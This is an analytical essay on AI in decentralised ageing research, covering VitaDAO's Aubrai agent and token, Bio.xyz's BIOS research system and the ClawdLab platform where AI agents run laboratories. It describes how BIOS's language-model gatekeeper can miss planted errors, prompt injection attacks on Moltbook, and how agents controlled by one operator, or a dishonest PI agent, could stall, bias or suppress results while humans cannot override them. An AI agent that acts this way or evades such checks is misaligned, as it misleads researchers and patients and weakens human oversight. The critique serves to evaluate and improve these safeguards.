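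Bio.xyz and VitaDAO acknowledge that the token grants no formal intellectual property rights, but suggest that it could help in patent discussions by establishing a date of invention. That date would be of limited use because most countries award a patent to whoever files first, and the United States moved to a similar system in 2013. The process could even hurt an inventor, since publishing an idea before filing can make it unpatentable in many countries. Applicants to the Hypothesis Challenge had to discuss their ideas with Aubrai's account on X, where posts are normally public. The Challenge promised confidentiality for proposals, but these came after the discussion on X.

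The quality threshold is also unclear. VitaDAO says only that "valid" hypotheses receive a token. In a sample exchange on the Challenge page, a researcher asks whether anyone has tried to rejuvenate the immune system by clearing aged cells from the thymus. In a single reply, Aubrai calls the idea compelling, points out a gap in the research, suggests a combined treatment and records the exchange on the blockchain. If real exchanges work this way, the threshold must be low.

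According to Manufacturing Chemist's *Bio Protocol raises $6.9m to launch AI-powered decentralised science platform*, Aubrai minted more than 1,000 hypotheses in its first weeks. Even over a full month, that would be more than 30 a day, which is more than a panel of scientists could assess properly. The count measures how much people used the agent and is very weak evidence of the quality of its ideas.

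### The agent advises and de Grey chooses

Applicants to the Hypothesis Challenge had to include a link to their exchange with Aubrai, so the agent had a required role even though de Grey made the final choice. Selected projects were eligible for up to $100,000 but were not guaranteed it. VitaDAO planned to fund the winners through VitaLabs, its own programme for early projects, and through IP token sales on Bio's launchpad, so a winner's funding might still have depended on people buying tokens. The researchers would receive ordinary currency as they reached milestones, under a standard research agreement, and would not lose their funding if they got a negative result.

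De Grey also advises VitaDAO and is president and chief science officer of the LEV Foundation, which receives 10% of the AUBRAI tokens. He leads the mouse study that the token is meant to support, and his notes helped train the agent. In December 2024, VitaDAO proposed exploring giving some of its own tokens from the study to the foundation and the principal investigator. BIOPSY-26 includes a share for the foundation but none for de Grey personally.

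One concern is that the foundation's tokens may gain value if the Challenge attracts attention to Aubrai, and that the mouse study could benefit from winning projects on related treatments. The rules don't specify what happens when an entry affects de Grey's own research. A subtler concern is that the agent advising applicants and de Grey, as judge, may share blind spots. An agent trained on de Grey's notes may steer applicants towards his view of ageing, and he may then find their proposals more convincing. VitaDAO's scientific evaluators provide a separate check because they reviewed the entries first, although VitaDAO is the largest AUBRAI holder.

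There is still a good case for letting an expert choose. De Grey has run a large mouse study and knows which experiments are practical. A single named person also can't blame a committee for the decision, which addresses Kratsios's complaint about review panels. And one person can support an unusual idea that a panel would reject. The foundation has experienced this with a European consortium it helped to organise, which applied for an EU grant and needed at least 4.0 out of 5 on each of three criteria. According to LEVF, the application scored 4.25 and 4.5 on two but 3.75 on the third, partly because an evaluator thought it lacked "radical novelty".

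Expert selection would be easier to defend if de Grey published reasons for each choice and recused himself when an entry concerned the foundation's work, neither of which would need a blockchain or a token vote.

VitaLabs offers some evidence of what the agent's advice adds. In early 2026, VitaDAO used Aubrai to help write questions for applicants to the programme's second season, so that they could fill gaps in their proposals and design a clearer first experiment (VitaDAO, 2026). VitaDAO (2026) reported in March that the programme had received more than 100 applications and taken over 30 applicants through a detailed review. One applicant had real experimental data and an approved clinical trial but had barely mentioned them before answering the questions.

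VitaDAO (2026) was more sober in its April newsletter, judging that every proposal had improved but that "no amount of revision could make the underlying problem more important." In March it had promised a community vote on the finalists, but in April it was rethinking the whole programme, and the newsletter mentions no vote. The judgement about the proposals is VitaDAO's own, and people also took part in the review, so it doesn't show how much the agent contributed. But it suggests that an agent able to improve proposals can't replace someone who can judge which problems matter.

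### The mouse study behind the token

AUBRAI is meant to support RMR2, the second Robust Mouse Rejuvenation study. Ordinary laboratory mice live for about two and a half years. The researchers want to start treatment at about a year and a half and keep the mice alive until three and a half, which would double their remaining life from one year to two. According to De Grey's funding page on Molecule, the best result so far from treatment at that age is about four extra months, a third of the goal.

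The first study, RMR1, combined four treatments and roughly matched those four months. LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* calls the result a "qualified win" for synergy. The foundation elsewhere describes the effects as additive, which is a weaker finding because synergistic treatments achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. The liquid used to inject one drug was toxic in pilot tests, so the team gave the drug by mouth instead.

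RMR2 is supposed to use at least eight treatments. The candidates on VitaDAO's project page include stem cells, partial reprogramming of cells to a younger state, a drug that kills aged cells, and the hormone oxytocin. The researchers would divide about 1,000 mice into ten groups. They would give some control mice sham treatments and leave others alone, to separate the effects of the drugs from the stress of handling.

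Eight treatments, each given or withheld, produce 256 combinations. Spreading 1,000 mice across all of them would leave about four mice in each. With ten groups, the researchers can test only a few combinations and have to choose which ones. An agent that had read the whole literature could plausibly help them choose.

Funding is a tighter limit. The first and second rounds of pilot studies would cost $200,000 each, and the main study at least $2.1 million. That minimum would cover only four new treatments, the same number that fell short in RMR1. Testing eight would require funding from elsewhere.

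The December 2024 proposal for VitaDAO's $75,000 in funding included IP tokens for the mouse project but did not mention an AI agent. Eight months later, Aubrai's American company was to receive the rights to the study, and the token was named after the agent. BIO holders voted to approve this arrangement, and they were not necessarily the VITA holders who had approved the funding.

### What happened after the vote

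BIOPSY-26 included a list of success criteria, which makes it possible to check the plan against later pages from Bio Protocol and VitaDAO.

| Part of the plan | What the later pages show |
|---|---|
| Launch the token | VitaDAO published the token's address and links to trading sites |
| Divide the tokens as approved | Bio's launchpad page shows the same percentages |
| Create the agent's wallet | Bio's page lists a wallet with "limited transaction authorization" |
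| Set up the six-signer wallet | No address or list of signers |
| Form the association and the company | No registration details or bylaws |
| Lock tokens in public contracts | No contract addresses |

The token launched almost immediately, and VitaDAO's project page gives 25 August, the day after the vote, as the project's start date. There is much less evidence for the safeguards. A wallet of this type lists its signers on the blockchain, so anyone could check whether the agent was ever added if the wallet's address were published. Without that address, we know that BIO holders approved an agent as a signer, but we can't confirm that it became one.

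The early claims of success came from Bio Protocol, and Manufacturing Chemist repeated one of them, that Aubrai had "generated more than $900,000 in research funding" within weeks. The article doesn't explain whether this came from token sales, trading fees or grants, or where the money went. That sum would have paid for both rounds of mouse pilots twice over, yet in December 2025 the foundation was asking donors for money to speed up those pilots, and VitaDAO's project page still lists funding of $75,000.

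Another reason to treat the article's claims carefully is that it describes VitaDAO's RNA therapy project as "dosing first patients in the UAE". The therapy is ARTAN's, and almost a year later VitaDAO (2026) still expected its first human study no earlier than late 2027.

The article also reports that Aubrai had "enabled immediate lab testing with agent-managed wallets", which does not necessarily mean that any tests were run. In December 2025, LEVF mentioned several interesting project ideas that had come from conversations between its supporters and Aubrai, but was still looking for money to pursue them. In February 2026, VitaDAO described a growing set of hypotheses "ready for experimental validation", which means nobody had yet tested them. It also reported a top score for Aubrai on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis.

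Under Bio's far more ambitious roadmap, Aubrai was supposed to carry out research from hypothesis through laboratory work to publication by the end of 2025. It was also supposed to have a public database of failed experiments, which could have been its most useful contribution, since scientists rarely publish their failures. By February 2026, VitaDAO was describing automated discovery as a "long-term vision".

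None of VitaDAO's newsletters from February, March, April or August 2026 names a winner of the Hypothesis Challenge, reports an experiment based on one of Aubrai's hypotheses, or mentions a vote to expand the agent's financial powers. The August issue does not mention Aubrai or the mouse study in its project news. The foundation had expected to begin the main study around mid-2026 and have significant results in 2028.

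## BIOS: when the AI scientist stops to ask a person

Aubrai's launch policy limits what the agent can do with its wallet, but it doesn't reveal mistakes in the agent's biological research. To catch those, someone has to check the research while it is under way. In BIOS, an AI research system from the team behind Bio Protocol, a language model decides when to ask a person to do so.

In *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) describe the design of BIOS, which they call Deep Research. All eight authors work for Bio.xyz. BIOS launched on 29 January 2026, and its Product Hunt listing (*BIOS*, 2026) includes the line "you choose how much control to keep".

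### One cycle of research

A user starts with a research question and can add data files, constraints and ideas. A planning agent turns these into literature tasks and analysis tasks. In the first cycle the system only searches the literature. From the second cycle on, it also analyses data in parallel.

The literature agent queries seven sources, including PubMed and a clinical trials register. It narrows several hundred candidate papers to between 15 and 25 and, in its thorough mode, reads the full text of those it can download. The analysis agent splits its task into small steps. For each step, it writes code, runs it, notes what the output shows and updates a list of facts and warnings about the dataset. If the code crashes, the agent gets the error message and tries again, up to a set number of times.

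A hypothesis agent then combines the results into a claim with citations, or revises the existing claim. A reflection agent extracts the main insights and adjusts the objective, and a discovery agent lists findings that look new. The planner then proposes the next tasks. When the system pauses for input, users can approve the plan, remove tasks, supply more data or change the question.

The findings carry over from cycle to cycle in a "world state", a structured summary of the objective, hypothesis, discoveries, methods and datasets. Weidener and colleagues prefer a summary to the full transcript because important findings are hard to find in a transcript among failed attempts and digressions. The DeepAutonomy Team's *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) offers some evidence that memory matters. Removing the memory module from its system, a rival to BIOS, cut the BixBench score from 79.0%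 to 56.6%.

Memory can also preserve mistakes. *OmicsBench* (2026) tested 12 models on long bioinformatics tasks divided into linked parts, and every model scored lower on the parts that used its own earlier answers.

### Two modes and seven reasons to pause

At the end of a cycle, a "continue research" agent decides whether to carry on or return to the user. Weidener and colleagues call it a gatekeeper. In semi-autonomous mode, the default, it should pause in seven situations:

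- Contradictions: the results include findings that can't both be true and that affect the main hypothesis, for example on whether a mechanism is protective or harmful.
- Ambiguous intent: the question has several possible meanings, or the work is heading somewhere the user may not want to go.
- Forked paths: the possible next steps are incompatible, and someone has to choose a strategy.
- Convergence: the hypothesis is stable and well supported, and more work would add little.
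- Low marginal value: the system has already answered the question well enough.
- Disputed interpretation: the same evidence supports competing conclusions, and choosing between them takes expert judgement.
- Unrequested complex analysis: the next step is a large job, such as training a model or analysing a whole genome, that the user didn't explicitly ask for.

If none of these applies and the next step is clear, the system continues for up to five cycles. Convergence and low marginal value are reasons to finish, so only the other five bring in a person while there is still a decision to make. None of the seven specifically covers bad data, an unsuitable statistical test or a dangerous line of research.

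Autonomous mode has no checkpoints and runs for up to twenty cycles, ending early if the planner proposes no further steps. The planner therefore both assigns the work and judges when it is complete. Weidener and colleagues took the idea for this mode from coding agents, which work in a loop until they meet criteria that the user set at the start.

BioAgents' *Deep Research*, part of the documentation for the system's public code, also describes a "steering" mode that runs one cycle and always asks for feedback. bio.xyz's *bios-deep-research* lists prices for three modes, and the one called "smart" appears to be the semi-autonomous mode.

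| Mode | Maximum cycles | When it asks the user | Price per run | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 1 | After the cycle | $0.20 | 5–20 minutes |
| Semi-autonomous | 5 | On any of the seven conditions, or at the limit | $1.00 | 15–60 minutes |
| Autonomous | 20 | After the run | $8.00 | 1–8 hours |

Five steering runs cost the same as one semi-autonomous run, so users who give up control save their own time but not money. Other AI agents can also pay for runs. The request for guidance then goes to a program, which might not pass it on to a person.

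### One question in both modes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a drug that slows cell growth protects the muscles of old mice. They upload a spreadsheet of gene activity in treated and untreated animals and ask for a comparison of a few muscle genes. This invented case shows where the two modes would differ.

| Cycle | What comes up | Semi-autonomous mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
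| 1 | Some papers report that treated mice keep more muscle, others that they lose it | Pauses for a contradiction. The researcher explains that these mice did no exercise, unlike those that lost muscle | Searches for more papers and adopts the more common view |
| 2 | Genes that break down protein are less active in treated mice. The drug may preserve muscle, or it may slow all gene activity | Pauses for a disputed interpretation. The researcher names genes that would tell the two apart | Adopts the view that the drug preserves muscle |
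| 3 | The work could turn to nerves or to stem cells | Pauses for a forked path. The researcher chooses nerves, because the laboratory has kept nerve tissue | Picks stem cells |
| 4 | The planner suggests comparing all 20,000 genes | Pauses for an unrequested complex analysis. The researcher approves it | Runs the analysis |
| 5 | New searches add little | Pauses for convergence | Ends when the planner has no more steps to propose |

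The researcher's most useful answers here were about how the mice had lived and which tissue was in the freezer. Only someone from the laboratory knew these details, which were not in any paper. An autonomous run might still reach the right conclusion, but it could also spend several cycles on stem cells that the laboratory cannot study.

### The case for asking only sometimes

Weidener and colleagues designed BIOS as an alternative to research agents that work for hours before delivering a report. Their main example is Kosmos, which takes up to 12 hours per run, reads about 1,500 papers and executes an average of 42,000 lines of code. If the researcher then finds that the run went wrong early on, they may have to repeat all of it. BIOS works in cycles that last minutes, so the researcher can correct its course and continue in the same session. This advantage mostly disappears in autonomous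 mode, where a run can take up to eight hours.

If BIOS asked for approval after every step, a researcher who had to approve forty routine searches would probably stop reading the requests, and might then approve one without noticing that it matters. Pausing only at selected steps saves the researcher's attention for decisions that need it.

The research that Weidener and colleagues cite for this approach is mixed. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together improved results on creative tasks but worsened them on decisions, and most of BIOS's pauses are for decisions. The design makes most sense when the person has information that the system lacks, as with the tissue in the freezer.

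### Problems that the gatekeeper misses

Suppose someone swapped the labels for the treated and untreated mice in the spreadsheet. The code runs, the charts look clean, and the result agrees with some published papers, so the gatekeeper finds no contradiction. Later cycles build on the false result until the hypothesis looks stable, which triggers the pause for convergence. The system then reports to the researcher that the question is settled.

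The weakness is that the gatekeeper is itself a language model and works largely from what the other agents have written. According to BioAgents, it receives the world state, the completed tasks, the hypothesis, the proposed next steps and the number of cycles so far. If the analysis agent misreads a column, the gatekeeper receives the misreading as a finding. A warning about the data can also be lost when the analysis agent condenses its work into an answer.

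The gatekeeper returns a yes or no on whether to continue, a confidence score from 0 to 100, and its reasons. In the published version of the main loop, only the yes or no controls what happens next, so a "yes" with a confidence of 20 would continue the run just as one with 95 would.

Hard-to-spot errors are common in this field. Phylo, which has a competing product, points out in *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) that a flawed biological analysis doesn't crash as bad software does, and can still produce a tidy chart and a confident interpretation. Laboratories may then spend months on experiments based on that analysis. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) tested agents with corrupted inputs and decoy files, and found that agents that could usually complete a whole analysis still made mistakes in individual steps.

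Such errors are more likely in longer runs. Weidener and colleagues note that a 1% error rate per step leads to a 63% chance of failure over 100 steps. At that rate, if each research cycle had ten steps, the chance of at least one error would be about 40% after five cycles and 87% after twenty. These figures assume that no later step corrects the error, although the reflection stage is supposed to do so.

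Weidener and colleagues don't report how often the gatekeeper pauses when it should, or how often it pauses unnecessarily. Both would be fairly easy to measure. Testers could plant contradictory papers, ambiguous questions and swapped labels in a set of projects, then count the misses and false alarms.

Without those figures, the safeguards to rely on are the ones that don't require the model to detect a problem. The five-cycle limit ensures that the user eventually sees the work, and steering mode ensures that they see it after each cycle. BioAgents' *Deep Research Mode* also describes an optional step in which the user answers clarifying questions and approves a plan before the run starts. This should reduce misunderstandings about the goal but can't reveal a problem that only appears in the data. Random pauses, which the system doesn't have, would let the user catch some of what the gatekeeper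 misses. Even then, the user would have to open the spreadsheet to find the swapped labels, because the summary would look fine.

### Tracing a claim to its source

The final report is meant to allow that kind of check. It presents each discovery with its background, the results, an assessment of its novelty and a list of the tasks that produced the evidence. Claims from the literature carry a DOI, a permanent identifier for a paper, and claims from data link to charts, tables and code notebooks.

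BioAgents gives an example about caloric restriction, a diet that extends life in many animals. The discovery is that the diet increases the activity of several genes involved in autophagy, the process by which cells recycle their own parts. It cites analysis task "ana-1", which found a 1.52-fold increase for one gene, and literature task "lit-1", which found papers linking autophagy to long life. A sceptical reader could check the calculation behind the 1.52 directly.

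The labels don't always identify a single task. In the code shown in BioAgents, an identifier consists only of the task type and the cycle number, so if the planner orders three literature searches in one cycle, all three get the same identifier. A separate job number could distinguish them, but that field is optional, and the literature task in the caloric restriction example doesn't have one.

The audit trail also stops at the outside services that run the searches and analyses. Bio.xyz published the code that coordinates the agents, but at the time of the paper it had not released its own literature and data-analysis components. Outsiders can inspect the outputs and rerun any notebook they receive, but they can't repeat the whole investigation on their own machines.

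### What the BixBench score measures

Weidener and colleagues tested only the data-analysis agent, using BixBench, a benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse. The version they used has 54 "capsules", each containing real biological data and questions with expert answers. One question is what percentage of the genes that change activity in one strain also do so in another.

The agent answered 48.8% of the questions correctly in its own words, as judged by another language model. The next best system in the comparison, K-Dense Analyst, scored 34.4%, and GPT-5 scored 22.9%. VitaDAO's February report of a top BixBench score for Aubrai probably refers to this result.

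The multiple-choice score was higher, at 64.4%, but it adds little information. A second model, rather than the agent, picked the options after reading the agent's written answers, without seeing the analysis. Of the 205 questions, 132 were correct under this score, compared with 100 under the other. Random guessing among four options would have corrected about 26 of the 105 wrong answers, compared with the actual gain of 32.

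One question shows how this could happen. The agent had to say in which group of health workers a tuberculosis vaccine had significantly changed the severity of COVID-19. It wrongly answered that there was no such group. The second model had to pick a group anyway and picked the right one, so the agent got a point. When "insufficient information" was also an option, the second model chose that. Weidener and colleagues consider the open answers the better guide to real research.

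Some of the open answers marked wrong may have been defensible. One BixBench question asks for an average across "all 5 trees" but supplies many more than five tree files. Others don't specify which statistical test to use. Phylo also found errors in the official answers and worked with experts to produce a corrected set of 50 questions, BixBench-Verified-50. The score of its own system, Biomni Lab, rose from 52.2% on the full benchmark to 88.7% on the corrected set. Bio.xyz ran its agent on the same 50 questions eleven times in late February and got 71.3% of the open answers right, according to its *bio-benchmark*. That was higher than the 61% to 65% scored by the general-purpose agents in Phylo's test, but lower than the 78.0% scored by the specialist system Edison Analysis.

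These results leave most of BIOS untested, including the literature search, the novelty check, the planner and the gatekeeper. Weidener and colleagues also did not compare the two modes on the same research question. Their case studies cover individual BixBench tasks, not a researcher steering an investigation.

The literature search covers only open-access papers, which Weidener and colleagues estimate excludes about half of the relevant literature in some fields. They cite Lau and Golder (2025), who report that AI tools with the same restriction found 39.5% of relevant studies, compared with 94.5% for conventional searches. BIOS may therefore label a finding as new when a paper behind a paywall has already reported it.

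### BixBench in late 2026

BIOS led BixBench only briefly. Biomni Lab passed it within two weeks of the product's launch. By April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 80.5% for a general-purpose model, and in September the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* raised the record to 82.4%, 33.6 points above Bio's January result. The corrected set is nearly saturated as well, as the title of Zhang's *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* indicates.

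*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), a harder successor that appeared in August, gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies, averaging 67 gigabytes each, and asked them to reproduce 138 tables and other results. The best model reproduced 48% of them closely enough to preserve their scientific meaning. By October, the top score on Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* leaderboard (2026) was 52%.

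The models did worst on results three or more steps from the raw data, averaging a 24% success rate. A BIOS run that builds on its own findings for twenty cycles could involve many more steps. The tasks also come with detailed instructions on methods, so Koch and colleagues caution that BixBench3 doesn't test whether an agent can decide which questions or analyses are worth pursuing. In autonomous mode, BIOS leaves that decision entirely to its planner.

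## ClawdLab: laboratories led and staffed by AI agents

BIOS always returns to the person who asked the question, even if that takes twenty cycles. ClawdLab, an open-source platform from the same team, lets AI agents make the decisions. They form a laboratory with an agent as its leader, divide the work, criticise the results and vote on them. The developers designed ClawdLab in early 2026 in response to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had serious problems within days.

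### A social network for agents

Moltbook's agents mostly ran on OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under another name. An OpenClaw agent runs on its owner's computer, takes instructions through services such as WhatsApp, and can install new abilities from a public registry. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* calls such an agent persistent because it has its own files and memory and keeps running when nobody is talking to it.

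Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. Agents could post, comment and vote on each other's posts, while people could only read. Within 72 hours the site had a claimed 1.5 million registered agents. *OpenClaw, Moltbook, and ClawdLab* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) collects the first studies of what happened there. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the agents, an average of 88 each. The site didn't limit sign-ups, and one researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

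Two researchers at Simula Research Laboratory, Riegler and Gautam, examined 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from Moltbook's first three days. Cryptocurrency activity made up 19.3% of the content. They also counted 506 prompt injection attacks, in which a post contains instructions meant to take control of any agent that reads it. Moltbook ranked posts by "karma", which came from other agents' votes, and these votes made cryptocurrency promotions and manifestos against humanity highly visible.

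The studies cover less than two weeks, and some share the same data, so what they observed may have been partly due to novelty. But even in a longer study, vote counts would reveal very little about a post if one person could own any number of accounts. That person could pose as many participants to sway votes or ratings, which is called a Sybil attack. Weidener and colleagues designed ClawdLab so that the output of research tools, rather than popularity, would determine which claims pass.

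### Five roles

Research on ClawdLab starts on a public forum where people and agents post and upvote questions. Any person or agent with an account can claim a popular question and found a lab to work on it. Agents then join the lab in one of five roles. The leader is the principal investigator, or PI.

| Role | Tasks it can carry out | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| PI | All five types | Plans the research, opens votes and closes investigations |
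| Scout | Literature review | Finds and summarises papers |
| Research analyst | Analysis and deep research | Runs computations and checks whether results replicate |
| Critic | Critique | Looks for faults in completed work |
| Synthesizer | Synthesis | Combines the results into a document |

The server enforces these limits, so a scout can't run a statistical analysis even if its owner tells it to. Within its role, an agent chooses its own methods and position on a scientific question. Its owner can also write a file describing its character, and could use it to instruct a critic to challenge every claim aggressively, for example.

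Agents in the same lab can run on different language models. Weidener and colleagues expect this to improve the lab's judgement, because a critic built on one model may notice mistakes that another model tends to make. They rely partly on the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that a majority of competent voters is more reliable than any one of them, provided they judge independently. If five agents each have a 70% chance of being right and err independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single agent.

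ClawdLab allows this variety but doesn't require it. According to bio-xyz's *ClawdLab*, the public description of the code, an agent doesn't even have to name its model when it registers.

### From proposal to vote

All the work in a lab takes the form of tasks, which go through these steps:

1. An agent proposes a task.
2. An agent with a suitable role picks it up.
3. That agent submits a result.
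4. Any member can file a critique that lists specific problems and may suggest a different task. The lab must resolve the critique before it can vote.
5. The PI opens a vote, and members approve, reject or abstain.

Suppose a lab is studying whether a drug protects inner ear cells. A scout finds thirty papers, and an analyst compares gene activity in treated and untreated cells. The critic objects that the treated cells came from younger animals. The analyst repeats the comparison using cells from animals of the same age, and the PI then puts the result to a vote.

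When an agent needs a literature search or a data analysis, it sends a request to ClawdLab's server, which acts as a proxy. The server adds the password for the outside service and forwards the request, so the agent never sees the password and can't leak it. The server also stores each request and its result as a record for the lab.

The PI also decides when an investigation is over. It sets a hypothesis and objectives at the start, and at the end it marks the hypothesis as proven, disproven, pivoted (the lab changed direction) or inconclusive. Under ClawdLab's agent protocol, the instructions that agents follow, the PI only has to give an outcome and a summary when it ends the investigation. Members vote on each task, but the protocol doesn't require them to vote on whether the hypothesis is proven.

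### What people can do

Bio Protocol advertises ClawdLab as a platform where agents work "with human oversight and full activity logs". bio-xyz describes the human role as asking questions, reviewing progress and offering guidance.

Weidener and colleagues specify that people can watch everything, join discussions and suggest research ideas, but cannot vote, change the status of a task or override an agent's decision. The principal investigator agent chooses whether to turn a suggestion into a task, and the other agents can ignore people's comments.

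Suppose a toxicologist sees that the lab studying ear cells has used ten times the safe dose. She can post a comment explaining the mistake. If the agents ignore it, the vote goes ahead and she can do nothing more within the lab, so the term "human oversight" overstates her power.

Some people outside a lab do have power over it. An agent's owner can switch it off or rewrite its character file, and the PI's owner can halt a whole lab this way. Bio, which runs the website, could presumably block an agent or cut off the research tools. These powers help the toxicologist only if she can persuade someone who holds them to act.

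There is a reasonable case for keeping people out of the vote. Researchers who want to know whether agents can do science without supervision have to let them try, and a wrong conclusion that stays on a website does little harm. But Weidener and colleagues imagine a patient's personal agent founding a lab on the patient's illness, recruiting agents that belong to people with the same condition, and ordering experiments from a laboratory that accepts requests from software. Such a lab would be spending money and producing results that sick people might act on.

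### The quorum in a lab of six

ClawdLab's documents differ on how many agents must vote. According to Weidener and colleagues and to bio-xyz, at least half of a lab's active members must vote, while ClawdLab's protocol requires more than half. Abstentions don't count, and at least two members must vote however small the lab is. A result passes if approvals outnumber rejections, so it fails if the vote is tied.

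In a lab of six, the quorum is therefore three votes under the first rule and four under the second.

| Votes cast | Approvals needed to pass | Rejections needed to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (enough only under the "at least half" rule) | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

Two of the six agents can get a result accepted under the looser rule, but the stricter rule requires at least three.

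How quickly agents respond may also affect the outcome of a vote. The protocol sets no deadline for voting, and it lists a command for opening a vote but none for closing one. A vote probably ends as soon as it reaches the quorum, so the quickest agents would decide it. The protocol has PIs and scouts check for work every 30 minutes, analysts and critics every hour, and synthesizers every two hours. At that pace, a PI and two scouts could settle a vote under the looser rule before the critic had seen it. Weidener and colleagues describe a cycle of 45 to 90 seconds for every agent, which would make this less likely.

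### One operator with four agents

Weidener and colleagues argue that flooding a lab with agents does no harm because the design has "structurally neutralised" vote flooding. An operator who added scouts and analysts would increase the lab's capacity to read papers and run computations without distorting its judgement. Scouts, analysts and critics cannot open a vote, and even a result that every agent approves still needs evidence from a research tool.

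This argument considers only votes to approve. Suppose one operator runs four of the six agents in the lab studying ear cells, and all four reject every result. Four rejections meet the quorum under either rule, and the other two agents can't outvote them. The lab will never accept another result, however good the evidence is.

The operator needs only three of the four agents to defeat any result, because a three-three tie counts as a rejection. With all four, the operator could also leave every vote open indefinitely by keeping them online and having them abstain, because the remaining two agents can't reach the quorum under either rule.

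Such an operator would be easy to notice, but the PI could do little about it. The protocol gives the PI no command for expelling a member. The PI can propose a new lab, but the operator's agents could presumably join that one too, because an agent only has to name the role it wants. Registering more agents is also easy. Each one needs a display name and a public key, which any computer can generate for free.

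A clever operator would be more selective about which results to approve. A company that sells the ear drug could have its four agents approve favourable results and reject unfavourable ones. Even if every approved result had sound evidence and every rejection had a plausible reason, the approved results would give a false picture of the drug because the failures would be missing. Pharmaceutical research already has this problem when companies publish only their successful trials.

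Even one hostile agent might be able to stall work, because any member can file a critique and the documents don't specify who decides when a critique is resolved. If the critic has to be satisfied, one agent can hold up any task indefinitely. If the PI can dismiss the objection, a critique has no force unless the PI agrees with it.

### A careless or dishonest PI

Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious PI could corrupt a lab by accepting work that lacks the required evidence. They call this a problem of trust in leadership and treat it as separate from Sybil attacks.

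The two may be hard to separate in practice. ClawdLab's protocol lists "pi" among the roles an agent can name when it joins a lab, and doesn't mention any approval for this or a limit of one PI per lab. The software may impose either anyway. If it doesn't, an operator who wants the power to open votes can get it by having an agent join as PI.

It is even easier for an operator to register two agents and found a new lab than to take over an existing one. The first agent joins as PI and does all the work, since a PI can carry out all five types of task. It then opens a vote, and both agents approve. The protocol instructs every agent to vote on each open task and makes no exception for an agent's own work. Two votes are enough, so the lab now has an "accepted" result that nobody independent has checked.

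Carelessness is probably a bigger risk than malice. The protocol gives the PI the objective of maintaining "objective clarity and pipeline flow", and its list of PI duties doesn't include checking a task's evidence. An agent that followed these instructions might open a vote on every finished task to keep work moving. A dishonest PI could also suppress an inconvenient result by never putting it to a vote, or declare a hypothesis proven after the lab had rejected every task that supported it.

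### Evidence from tools

The developers mainly respond that votes matter less than they seem to, because members would only be confirming that work met a standard of evidence. Weidener and colleagues want each field to have its own standard. A mathematics task would need the log of a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof. A computational biology task would need a structure prediction with a score above some threshold.

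This is the best idea in the design. A proof checker returns the same result whether an operator controls one agent or a thousand, so the approach could work very well in mathematics.

Using tools instead of votes to settle claims is less convincing in biology, where few questions have a tool that can answer them. A structure prediction score measures how confident the software is about a protein's shape. It doesn't show whether the protein causes deafness or whether a drug that binds to it would help. Somebody in the lab would still have to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, which means returning to a vote.

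ClawdLab's protocol also doesn't contain these standards. An agent must submit a structured result to complete a task, but the result doesn't need a minimum score or a record from a research tool. The protocol advises scouts and analysts to use the logged services for searches and computations. If a service keeps failing, the agent may submit a partial result and list what is missing. This is a sensible way to handle a broken service, but it means a task can reach a vote with evidence missing.

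The tools also rely on AI. The analysis service uses what the protocol calls a data scientist agent, which writes and runs Python code. This is probably the BIOS analysis agent or a close variant. The BIOS agent got fewer than half of BixBench's open questions right. The proxy would store wrong analyses along with right ones. If all six agents relied on the same wrong analysis, they would share its error, and using different language models for each role would help only if one of them checked the analysis.

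### Who checks the log

Weidener and colleagues add that anyone can audit the results, tool outputs, critiques and votes. This is an advantage over most human laboratories, which rarely publish their internal arguments or discarded analyses. An outsider who doubts a result could look up which agents voted for it and what reasons they gave.

Someone has to audit the agents' work, but no one is assigned to do it. At the protocol's pace, a lab with a PI, two scouts, an analyst, a critic and a synthesizer would wake its agents 204 times a day. Agents have to post a message before and after every significant action, so a busy lab could easily produce more text than a volunteer would want to read. VitaDAO pays its senior reviewers a fee for each project, but ClawdLab has no paid auditors. The lab's critic agent does some of the auditing, but it may belong to the same operator as the agents it checks.

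An auditor would also find gaps in the log. Agents can use their own search and coding tools outside the proxy, and the server doesn't record those steps. The log lists the agents but may not show who owns them, because the registration request has no field for an owner. If one operator ran four agents, they would appear as four separate members. An auditor might suspect a connection if they always voted together, but couldn't prove it from the log.

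In the version of ClawdLab that Weidener and colleagues describe, the log consists of timestamped entries in an ordinary database, so whoever runs the database could presumably change an entry without leaving an obvious trace. They list signed claims, which would make tampering evident, as a planned addition. bio-xyz lists "cryptographic auditability" among the platform's principles, though, and *pAI/MSc* (2026), a paper about another AI research system, notes a similar claim on ClawdLab's website.

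An auditor who finds a mistake can only report it. ClawdLab gives people no way to reverse a vote or reopen an investigation, so correction depends on the agents that made the mistake or on their owners.

### Checking protein records

Weidener and colleagues illustrate the platform with a lab called Protein Annotation Sanity Checker. Protein databases label what each part of a protein does, and software copies many of these labels from similar proteins, so one wrong label can spread to many records. The lab looked for patterns of error in records of protein domains, enzyme active sites, and the places where enzymes bind helper molecules.

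The PI agent broke the question into tasks, other agents worked on them, and the lab combined their findings into a report. The synthesis took five minutes and needed no human intervention.

The demonstration shows that agents in separate roles can pass work to each other and produce a document, which is useful to know because long chains of agents often break down. The five-minute figure is less informative because it measures how fast the lab could write its conclusions, and a lab that had flagged the wrong records could have written them just as quickly.

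Database curators could test the lab's accuracy fairly easily by checking a sample of the flagged records against published experiments, or by planting a hundred known errors and counting how many the lab found. Running the same test with a single agent would also show whether the five roles and the voting improve the result.

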